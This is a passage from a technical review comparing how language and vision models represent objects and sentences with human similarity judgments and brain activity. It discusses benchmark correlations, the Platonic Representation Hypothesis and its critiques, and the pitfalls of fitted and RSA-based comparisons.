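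Alignment also varied with the concept. Models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food, and worse on words with several meanings. People saw a photograph of a mouse and could tell it was a rodent, but a model that reads "mouse" in a set with "computer screen" could reasonably take it for a computer accessory. In such cases, a low score may reflect the wording of the question.

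### Six benchmarks

The researchers next compared alignment with public benchmark scores for the models that had them. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance two measures have in common.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with Procrustes R² | Shared variance | Correlation with RSA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | difficult tasks from BIG-Bench | 0.74 | 55% | 0.64 |
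| MMLU | knowledge of many school and university subjects | 0.71 | 50% | 0.62 |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 0.68 | 46% | 0.67 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 0.61 | 37% | 0.51 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 0.56 | 31% | 0.46 |
| MUSR | reasoning in several steps about a story | 0.36 | 13% | 0.33 |

Alignment correlates more strongly with broad knowledge and instruction following than with specialised reasoning. This makes sense because the similarity task requires knowing what things such as a bassoon are and answering in the requested form, but doesn't require multi-step reasoning.

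The three alignment measures, Procrustes R², CKA and RSA, ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but the choice of measure still affects the comparison with benchmarks. Under Procrustes R², BIG-Bench Hard has the strongest correlation with alignment of the benchmarks, at 0.74, or 55% shared variance. Under RSA, its shared variance is 41%, and IFEval's is slightly higher. These correlations are also uncertain. If 50 models had public scores, the 95% confidence interval around 0.74 would run from about 0.58 to 0.84.

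Studdiford and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are insufficient because none accounts for all the variance in alignment, but noise alone would stop any benchmark from doing so. A fairer test would combine several benchmarks. BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval correlate at only 0.44, so each adds information that the other lacks. If we assume the published correlations all come from the same models, the two benchmarks together would explain about 70% of the variance in alignment. Someone with both scores could then predict a model's alignment fairly well without measuring it.

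The same calculation gives a partial correlation of 0.59 between IFEval and alignment when BIG-Bench Hard is held constant. So among models that do equally well on difficult tasks, those that follow instructions better also tend to score higher on alignment. Again, this would be expected if the alignment score partly measures test-taking.

For vision networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.099 between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people's odd-one-out choices. The relationship may be closer for language models partly because the 77 include some that can barely answer a question. These do badly on every test, which raises all the correlations. Among competent models, the relationship could be much weaker. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4 and 27 billion parameters differ by only 0.022 in alignment, although the larger is presumably better at most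 tasks.

### GPT-5.4 and FastText

The researchers added GPT-5.4, a closed OpenAI model, to estimate an upper limit on the alignment of models with high benchmark scores. It scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, but some open models with much lower scores were more aligned with people.

The comparison also included FastText, which is essentially a table with one vector for each word, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. The vector for "bow" is the same whether the sentence is about archery or ribbons. FastText can't follow an instruction or answer a question, and it is much smaller than any of the language models, yet its alignment was notably high.

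GPT-5.4's result supports the claim that accuracy does not determine alignment. But its result and FastText's both count against using alignment as a general guide to ability. GPT-5.4 can do far more than the open models that score higher on alignment. FastText, a table of word vectors, can do almost nothing that the benchmarks test, yet ranking by alignment alone would put it alongside models that can write programs.

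This conclusion has some caveats. GPT-5.4 is a single model, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones. The THINGS participants typically chose in under three seconds, so a model that reasons carefully about definitions might give sensible answers that match quick human ones less well. The comparison with FastText also isn't quite fair to the language models, because the researchers used FastText's vectors directly but had to reconstruct each language model's embedding from answers that included some randomness and misunderstandings.

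FastText's score also shows how much of human similarity judgment is present in the statistics of text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) similarly reports that language models trained only to predict text form representations that capture people's judgments and match their brain activity. A high score on THINGS may therefore require little more than good knowledge of how people use nouns.

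### Asking a model or reading its activations

The alignment score is itself behavioural, computed from the models' answers, because Studdiford and colleagues had no general way to find comparable knowledge inside different families of models. This also let them include GPT-5.4, whose activations outsiders can't see. The weakness is that asking a different question might reveal a different arrangement of the same concepts.

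How a language model appears to organise objects may depend on how it is tested. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), which shares three authors with the 77-model study, compared three methods for people and a language model: listing each object's features, judging triples and rating pairs. The methods gave much the same structure for people, but no two of them agreed as well for the model. An embedding built from the model's verified feature lists was also closer to people's than vectors taken from inside GPT-3 were. Newer models may be more consistent, but the experiment with 77 models used only one kind of question, so it could not test this.

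Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared two open models' odd-one-out answers with their internal vectors. For each model, they built one table of similarities among 48 objects from the answers and another from the angles between the vectors. The table below gives the correlations.

| Model | Answers and vectors | Answers and people | Vectors and people |
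|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B (text and images) | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Llama's answers and vectors match people about equally well but agree only moderately with each other, so each must capture some human-like structure that the other misses. Qwen2-VL's answers scored much higher than its vectors. Du and colleagues take this as support for studying closed models through their answers, but it also means a claim about a model's representations depends on how the researchers obtained those representations.

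Even within a single model, measured alignment depends on which activations researchers examine. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* first identifies the neurons responsible for a particular concept, such as "cat", and then studies their activity. It reports that these neurons' activity patterns match human representations about as closely as people match one another. Other activations from the same model could show weaker alignment.

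### Object concepts in GPT-3.5 and Gemini

In the main part of their study, Du and colleagues repeated the full THINGS experiment with two closed models. They gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 pictures of them, and collected about 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from each. They then fitted SPoSE embeddings to these choices and kept 66 dimensions, the same number as in the human embedding.

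An embedding is only a good summary of a model if it predicts the model's own choices.

| | Correct predictions of new choices | Noise ceiling | Share of the possible gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 74% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% | 74% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 91% |

Du and colleagues report higher shares (87%, 86% and 95%) because they divide the first column by the second without subtracting the 33.3% expected from guessing. With chance subtracted, the embeddings miss about a quarter of what is predictable in the models' choices, compared with less than a tenth for people. Some of the models' behaviour therefore doesn't fit a fixed map of objects, or at least not one of this kind.

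The models' embeddings resemble those derived from people in some ways. When the researchers used the embeddings to sort objects into 18 categories, accuracy was 83.4% with those from GPT-3.5, 78.3% with Gemini's and 87.1% with people's, compared with about 10% by chance. All three sets had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. The models' embeddings also corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond selectively to bodies, faces and places.

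Dimensions for white, red, black, tubular and spherical objects appeared only in the human embedding, while the models had narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. Gemini was given pictures of the objects, so a lack of pictures can't explain the difference in its case. Du and colleagues caution that lacking a dimension doesn't mean being unable to recognise what it describes, since people can recognise vegetables but seem to treat them as part of food. A model with these dimensions would do well on triples that depend on an object's category and worse on those that depend on its appearance.

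The two studies seem to conflict on whether multimodal models align better with people. According to Xinhua (2025), multimodal models matched people's choices better in Du and colleagues' comparison. Studdiford and colleagues found that training with images predicted lower alignment once they controlled for other properties. However, every model in their larger study read only names, so the multimodal models had no pictures to use. The study also included few multimodal models, and the researchers warn against firm conclusions about them.

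### Sentences with the same words in different roles

Object names test only the meaning of single words. They don't test the difference between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which contain the same words but describe different events. Dolan (2026) gives this example in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, a report on a brain-imaging experiment that used such pairs to compare people with language models.

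Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) wrote 108 sentences, in six groups of 18, for *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*. Each group started from one sentence, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director." Some variants added details that hardly changed the event. Others swapped the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment." The sentences form 5,778 pairs. In 918 of these, both sentences come from the same group and share many words. Thirty people read every sentence, most of them four times, in a high-resolution fMRI scanner.

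The researchers used RSA to compare brain activity with several ways of representing a sentence:

- The simplest averages the vectors of the words and ignores their order.
- Five transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, each turn the sentence into one vector.
- A role-based model uses GPT-4 to label who acts, what they act on, where and so on, then compares two sentences role by role.
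- A graph model represents the sentence as a network of participants and relations.

Across all pairs, every method correlated positively with activity in the brain's language regions, because most pairs differ in their words. But the results were very different on the 918 difficult pairs. The researchers also compared the methods with similarity ratings from a separate group of about 490 people.

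| Method | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Role-based model | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| Graph model | 0.047 | 0.533 |

The word average does so badly because a swapped sentence contains almost the same words as the original. It therefore treats the two as nearly identical, while brain activity shows them to be quite different. The transformers make the same kind of error to a lesser degree. Fodor and colleagues predicted the order of the first three methods before they ran the study.

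These results also help explain FastText's high score. Averaging word vectors is the simplest way to extend something like FastText to sentences, and it gave the worst match to the brain when word order mattered. The 128 THINGS concepts can't reveal this weakness because they are individual objects, with no word order to interpret. An earlier study, *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, found that the match between language models and brain activity depends mainly on the meanings of the words, and much less on how they are arranged. A model could therefore align well with the brain on ordinary sentences and still have the same weakness.

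The study is weaker evidence about what language models understand. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of each pair, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838 on the difficult pairs, better than any other method. The role-based model also relies on GPT-4 to identify the roles. So GPT-4 can identify who brought what to whom, and the researchers stress that transformers do encode such information. They found that a single vector for the whole sentence doesn't reflect this information the way brain activity does. The five transformers were also fairly old or specialised, and one was an OpenAI model built to produce vectors for search and comparison. A further test of Llama 3 also gave mostly negative correlations, although two early layers had slightly positive ones.

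The brain data are also puzzling, because people's own similarity ratings of the difficult pairs had almost no correlation with brain activity. The role-based model's correlation was higher. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks differed too much, because the raters compared two sentences side by side while the people in the scanner read one at a time. That is plausible, but it means that a model can't closely match both the ratings and the brain activity on these sentences. GPT-4's answers can therefore be very human-like when judged by the ratings, even though the transformers' vectors are not human-like when judged by the scans.

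Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, compared 17 language models with the timing of brain signals in people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. They conclude that larger models and more context bring a model's sequence of computations closer to the brain's. This agrees with the role of context length in the 77-model regression, though Studdiford and colleagues' task needs very little context.

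Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, argues that such matches can narrow the possible mechanisms but cannot identify one. He is responding to researchers who suggest that language models and brains may share computational principles. In the word-order study, for example, the method that best matched the brain on difficult sentences divides each sentence into eight roles and gives the verb a fixed weight of 3, the main participants 2 and the location 0.5. The researchers chose those weights by hand, and nobody supposes that the brain uses them.

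## Do more capable models converge on the same representations?

The 77 language models varied in how well they matched people, and their benchmark scores predicted part of that variation. If all sufficiently capable models converged on one representation of the world, and people shared it, then improving a model's accuracy would eventually align it with people too, and researchers could simply wait for better models.

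Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, for different goals, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should arrive at the same representation.

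### Counting shared neighbours

To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers need pairs of pictures and captions. The vision model represents each picture and the language model represents each caption. For each pair $i$, the researchers list the $k$ pictures closest to its picture, $N_k^{\text{img}}(i)$, and the $k$ captions closest to its caption, $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$. The score is the average share of pairs that appear in both lists:

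$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k^{\text{img}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\rvert}{k}.$$

The measure runs from 0 to 1, and two unrelated models would score about $k/(n-1)$. It ignores the distances to the neighbours and everything outside the neighbour lists.

The score depends heavily on how large $k$ is relative to the number of items, as the invented models A and B illustrate. With $k=1$, people and model A both match the dog with the fish and the truck with the boat, so model A scores 1. Model B matches the fish with the boat and the dog with the truck, so it scores 0. With $k=2$, model B also scores 1, because each object's list now leaves out only the object least similar to it, and model B agrees with people on which object that is.

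Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions and set $k$ to 10, which makes the chance level about 0.01. CKA showed only a very weak trend. They considered it too strict for their purpose because it also counts how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

### The original evidence and the proposed causes

Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models, and better vision models shared more neighbours with language models. Language models more similar to DINOv2 scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, although GSM8K scores rose abruptly rather than steadily.

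Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more of the 19 test tasks also had more similar representations to one another. Many of the models were small networks, some trained on synthetic images, so the variety among the weaker ones may partly reflect their unusual training data.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger models are better able to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and the researchers expect this tendency to grow with size.

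They also describe an idealised case in which convergence follows mathematically. Certain networks learn to tell things that occur together from things that don't. At their best, the similarity they assign to $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If two objects each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, they co-occur five times as often as they would by chance, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. If every event produced exactly one picture and one caption, pictures and captions would have the same co-occurrence statistics, and a network trained on either would learn the same similarities.

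Real pictures and captions don't correspond exactly, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also point out that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The highest similarity they found between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

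### Correcting for width and depth

Larger models can look more similar than they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, with a limited number of items, measures such as CKA give even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of units in a layer. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their highest score is greater by chance alone.

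The correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture goes with a random one, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the choice of the best layers. The score $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled analyses exceed becomes the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. CKA scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall layout, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. Because the corrected CKA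 correlation is still positive, the result weakens the evidence for a shared layout but doesn't rule one out.

### Shared links or shared distances

CKA differs from the nearest-neighbour measure in two ways: it covers all the items instead of only close ones, and it depends on numerical similarities instead of which items are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested these differences separately on the same 204 pairs. Its global measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items. Two models score highly if their trees contain the same links, even if the links differ in length.

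This global score also rose with model size, and its correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968. You et al. conclude that models converge on both local and global relationships. But a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links are local. This overlap accounts for some of the correlation.

The researchers next required shared links to have similar lengths. They gave each link the weight

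$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log d_X - \log d_Y\rvert}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and $\tau$ now sets how much disagreement to tolerate.

| Tolerance $\tau$ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Nearest-neighbour score kept | Spanning-tree score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

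Scores have to fall as the test becomes stricter, and at the lowest tolerance shown, even a 1% difference in length removes most of a link's weight. The increase in scores with model size also weakened, which is more informative. Larger models agreed more about which items belong together, but any increase in agreement about how far apart those items are was much less clear.

### Comparing millions of pictures

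*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether even shared neighbours are much evidence of convergence. Among only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may simply be other vehicles. Among a million, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model can find captions that name the same make.

With $k$ fixed at 10 neighbours, the overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million items. This is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 under the same conditions. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when $k$ was instead set to 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original experiment measured agreement about broad groups.

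More detailed captions only partly closed the gap between vision and language models. On ImageNet, their RSA score stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, at only 51–58% of the score between two vision models. Language models arranged fine differences within a category in almost the same way as one another, but differently from vision models.

Koepke and colleagues also checked the original trend in 55 language models. Newer models did not follow it on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued for HellaSwag and for predicting Wikipedia text.

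### Knowledge, mathematics and similarity to vision models

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the short, noisy Wikipedia captions were hiding the trend. They compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 on several collections, including DOCCI, whose long, human-written captions describe each picture in detail.

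| Language test | Captions | Correlation with similarity to DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| MMLU | CC3M, short synthetic captions | 0.26 (not significant) |
| MMLU | DOCCI | 0.66 |
| MMLU | DOCCI, cut to a tenth of the length | 0.59 |
| ARC (science questions) | DOCCI | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | DOCCI | not significant |

Caption quality therefore seems to matter more than caption length. But with 21 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.85 for DOCCI and from 0.04 to 0.74 for Wikipedia, so the difference between DOCCI and Wikipedia is uncertain.

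The difference between tests is more relevant to the argument about accuracy. MMLU and ARC test knowledge of things that also appear in pictures, while GSM8K mainly tests calculation. Herbst and colleagues conclude that similarity to vision models is not a universal proxy for ability. A model could become much better at mathematics without its representations becoming more similar to a vision model's. Their result also conflicts with the original report that GSM8K scores rise with similarity to DINOv2.

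A text model can also have representations similar to those of vision models without being very capable. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a text model with 109 million parameters to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same scene. On the Wikipedia benchmark, it scored 0.184 for similarity to the vision model DINOv2, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which is about 660 times larger. The small model only turns text into vectors, so, like FastText, it scores well on alignment but lacks most of the abilities that benchmarks test.

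Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, under idealised conditions, separately trained models of this kind learn the same representation up to a rotation. The main condition is that their training pairs connect the same states of the world. Ordinary language models learn from a passage and its continuation, which share an author's wording as well as a subject. A model that represents the wording uses part of its capacity on something that pictures don't contain. On this account, convergence depends on what a model learns from, and scaling up is an inefficient way to achieve it.

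### Rotating one model onto another

The strongest evidence for convergence comes from experiments that transfer concepts between models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They used some of the words to fit a rotation from one model's directions to another's, then tested the rotation on other words.

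In one test, researchers took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only Llama model, rotated it and added it to the activity of a vision-language model processing a photograph of a dog. The second model then answered "elephant". Similar transfers worked with image classifiers that had never been trained on text. Across 23 language models, the centered kernel alignment (CKA, a measure of representational similarity) between these directions averaged 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. Agreement rose with model size up to about one billion parameters, then levelled off.

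*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) cites a similar result by Cheng and colleagues, who linked language models by a simple rotation and scaling. Much of this evidence compares language models with one another, and Koepke and colleagues also found these models to be very similar. The transfers to vision models are more surprising, but turning a dog into an elephant requires the models to agree only on broad kinds of animal, not on finer distinctions such as the differences between two beagles.

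*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement between models also doesn't establish that they represent reality. If most photographs of cows show grass, many networks could learn to rely on the grass. They would then agree with one another and still be wrong about a cow on a beach. Similarly, in the texture experiments, networks made much the same errors as one another, but not the same errors as people.

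### What 162 vision models have in common

We therefore need a separate test of whether convergence brings models closer to people. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) reports a geometry shared across people's brains in fMRI recordings, which is some evidence of a common human target. Mahner and colleagues tested whether the parts of a representation that many vision models share are also the parts that match people.

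They showed 162 models the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each THINGS concept. From each model's table of similarities they extracted 50 dimensions, which give every photograph a non-negative weight, much as the human THINGS embedding does for objects. For every two models, an algorithm matched the dimensions one to one. The universality of dimension $k$ in model $m$ is its average similarity to its matches in the other models:

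$$u(m,k) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\neq m}\cos^2\big(w_{m,k},\,w_{m',\pi(k)}\big),$$

where $w$ is a dimension's list of weights, $\pi(k)$ is the matching dimension and $M$ is the number of models. The researchers then adjusted the scores so that chance agreement gives 0.

The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54 for universality. Repeated analyses of the same model agreed at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from identical across models. People who looked at each dimension's highest-weighted photographs found no common theme for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions grouped objects by meaning, sometimes together with appearance.

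A model's average universality was not correlated with its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or its number of parameters (0.08). But models with more universal dimensions better predicted people's odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.76) and activity in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques (0.74). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of human choices on average, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% by chance.

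This is good evidence that models can come to share human-like structure for reasons other than accuracy. However, the comparison is slightly uneven, because only 101 of the models had an ImageNet score, while the correlations with people and monkeys include all 162. The 162 include 25 networks trained on separate tasks, such as removing noise from images, and these had unusually low universality. If they also matched people poorly, they would have strengthened those correlations without affecting the one for accuracy.

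The finding also seems to conflict with the result that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more similar to each other. The two studies measured both similarity and ability differently, and the study of 78 models included many weak networks. Models may converge as they go from poor to competent and then mostly stop, much as agreement between language models levelled off at about one billion parameters.

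Training on human judgments with AligNet's method made eight of the nine models tested by Mahner and colleagues more universal. Those eight also became better at predicting human choices and monkey brain activity. The study's sample consists mostly of models built for tasks people find useful, so some of what the models share may reflect their developers' aims.

### Where visual cortex and models diverge

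*Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) assumes by default that capable networks and brains converge, and asks where they don't. Like Linsley and colleagues, Mineault thinks neuroscientists can't simply wait for AI to improve.

One gap Mineault describes is in how well networks predict brain activity. The share of variance they explain in the inferotemporal cortex has stayed at about half for ten years. This plateau, together with the decline and levelling off that Linsley's and Schrimpf's groups found, leads him to conclude that vision models and brains are not on a path to convergence.

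Some of the missing half may not reflect a difference in representation. Gokce and colleagues found that prediction improved most when they used more brain recordings to fit the mapping from model to brain. With too few recordings, a good model can predict neurons poorly because the mapping is badly fitted. But a shortage of recordings doesn't explain why larger networks and more training data stop helping when the amount of brain data stays the same.

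Mineault cites work in which brain activity predicted networks' units less well than the networks predicted brain activity, which suggests that networks represent features that brains do not. He reconciles this with the finding that brains and networks share a small set of universal dimensions by arguing that the usual measures mostly reflect the directions along which responses vary most. A network could share those directions with the brain and still have many dimensions of its own, each with too little variance to affect the score.

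The 162-model study suggests that models also differ in more important dimensions than these. When Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time, the model-specific dimensions affected a model's similarity table about as much as the universal ones. A model can therefore contain the structure shared by people and other models, while its similarity table still depends partly on features specific to that model.

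## When an alignment score picks the wrong model

It is hard to check whether a study has correctly identified the network that organises objects most like people do, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, addressed this with a model-recovery test. They had one network produce odd-one-out answers, analysed those answers as if they were human, and checked whether the analysis identified the network that had produced them.

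### Twenty networks and a known answer

The test follows the method that Muttenthaler and colleagues used with THINGS, in which a fitted matrix reweights and mixes a network's dimensions. Before turning the resulting similarities into choice probabilities, the researchers divide them by a number $T$, and a higher $T$ makes the choices more random. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers fitted a matrix for each of 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million human choices.
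2. They set $T$ for each network so that its answers varied as much as people's, which gives a noise ceiling of 67.8%.
3. One fitted network, the source, answered a new set of random triples.
4. All 20 networks, including the source, went back to their original representations and fitted new matrices to these artificial answers.
5. Each network predicted further answers, about images that its fit had not used. The test succeeded if the source predicted them best.

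Every network was the source 30 times at each of 18 dataset sizes, so each size had 600 simulations. Picking a network at random would succeed 5% of the time.

| Training triples | What had to be right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand | the network, out of 20 | below 20% |
| 100,000 | the network, out of 20 | below 50% |
| 4.2 million | the network, out of 20 | just below 80% |
| 4.2 million | the network, out of 30 | about 70% |
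| 4.2 million | its type of training objective, out of three | 73.7% |
| 4.2 million | convolutional network or transformer | 70.3% |

The largest simulations used nearly as much data as THINGS contains, and by that point adding more data barely helped. The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because nearly a third of the simulations gave the wrong answer even though only two were possible.

The mistakes were also systematic. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 repeatedly scored highest on answers that other networks had produced. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own answers. Networks with more units might have had an advantage because they have larger matrices to fit. Avitan and Golan therefore repeated the test with every network reduced to 500 dimensions, but the success rate did not improve.

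### Why fitting makes networks harder to tell apart

In the invented example, a fitted matrix can correct model B's emphasis, so that B predicts people's choices as well as a model that had the right emphasis from the start. A network that doesn't represent the land–water distinction at all would still fail, because no matrix can create it. A fitted score therefore shows which distinctions a network contains, but not how much weight it gave them before the fit.

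The real networks became more alike in the same way. These are some of the figures for agreement with people on THINGS:

| Network | No fitting | One weight per unit | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 44.9% | 47.5% | 53.5% |
| SimCLR | 38.8% | 51.0% | 56.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9% | 39.9% | 50.7% |
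| Average of all 20 | 43.2% | 49.4% | 55.5% |

(Muttenthaler and colleagues reported only 37.0% for a ViT-L/16 without fitting, probably because they used a different trained version.) Fitting cut the gap between the best and worst networks from 17 points to 9. It also changed their ranking, with SimCLR rising from 17th place to fifth and ConvNeXt-L falling from sixth to 16th.

The source model can lose on its own answers because its matrix has to be estimated again from a limited number of noisy answers. Similar scores alone wouldn't make it lose, since it is the only network that can reproduce those answers exactly. Suppose model B is the source. Its fitted answers resemble people's, and so does model A's original space. A's space therefore needs little change to fit the answers, while B's needs a large change that has to be estimated again, so A can score higher on answers that B produced.

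A regression supports this explanation. Avitan and Golan measured how much fitting changed each network's table of distances, using 1 minus the correlation between the tables before and after fitting. The shift was 0.17 for the CLIP network that won too often and 0.54 for DINOv2. Sources with larger shifts had a smaller lead over their rivals (coefficient −0.25), and rivals with larger shifts were easier to beat (coefficient 0.50).

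The third significant factor was the source's effective dimensionality after fitting (−0.46). This is roughly the number of directions that carry much of the variance:

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Two directions with equal variance give 2, and two with variances of 9 and 1 give 1.2. The value was about 16 for the CLIP network and 137 for Barlow Twins. A source with more directions presumably needs more answers to pin them all down.

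### Better predictions or a better identification

Researchers could fit a less flexible matrix. When Avitan and Golan varied the matrix's flexibility, the less flexible versions identified the source more often but predicted people's choices less well. Without any fitting, average agreement with people is 12 points lower than with a full matrix. This loss matters because a network could process objects much as people do and still weight a few features differently.

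Some of the flexibility seems unnecessary, though. A narrower matrix that keeps only 30 dimensions did slightly better than the full one for 16 of the 20 networks, with an average of 55.7%. The best fitted networks, at 59.6%, are only about three-quarters of the way from chance to the noise ceiling of 67.8%, although the paper describes them as close to it. Another network could still predict people better, and it might be easier to identify.

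The exact success rates depend on which networks compete, and a wrong winner may be nearly as good as the right one. The test is also easier than real research in one respect, because the true source is always among the candidates, whereas the human mind is not one of the 20 networks. An analysis that fails this test can't be trusted to pick the most human-like network, but passing would not be enough to make it trustworthy.

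The result matters most for studies that rank fitted networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues' best networks scored within two points of one another after the transformation, too close to tell which is most like people. The result matters less for the 77 language models, because Procrustes R² allows much less flexible fitting. AligNet uses a fitted matrix to build its teacher, but the evidence for it comes from how well the students do at other tasks.

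Brain studies also often fit the networks to the data, and the networks again look similar. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, by Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, compared nine architectures on fMRI responses to 62 pictures of objects. All nine did well once the researchers had trained them and fitted them to the brain data. Avitan and Golan caution that their success rates can't be applied to brain recordings, which have a different kind of noise.

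Some researchers doubt that prediction and identification have to conflict. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes allowing a model only the kinds of transformation needed to map one animal's responses onto another's. If a simple transformation is enough to match two monkeys' neural responses, a network that needs a more flexible one is less similar to the monkeys than they are to each other. This gives a principled limit on how flexibly a model can be fitted to brain data. Setting a similar limit for similarity judgments would require many answers from each person, whereas THINGS pools a few hundred answers from each of thousands of people.

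### When texture imitates shape

RSA in its usual form involves no fitting, so it avoids this problem, but it can still favour the wrong model. Networks that rely heavily on texture have scored well on RSA against human and monkey visual cortex, even though people and monkeys recognise objects mainly by shape. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*: in natural images, things with similar shapes tend to have similar textures, so two observers can produce much the same table of distances from different features.

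In an invented example, one observer looks only at shape and places four pictures along a line: dog at 1, cat at 2, plane at 7 and ship at 9. Another looks only at texture and places the dog at 1, the cat at 3, the plane at 8 and the ship at 9. The table ranks the six distances between pictures from smallest to largest. The last column uses edited pictures in which the cat has the plane's metal surface and the plane has the cat's fur.

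| Pair | Shape observer | Texture observer, ordinary pictures | Texture observer, edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| plane–ship | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| cat–plane | 3 | 3 | 3 |
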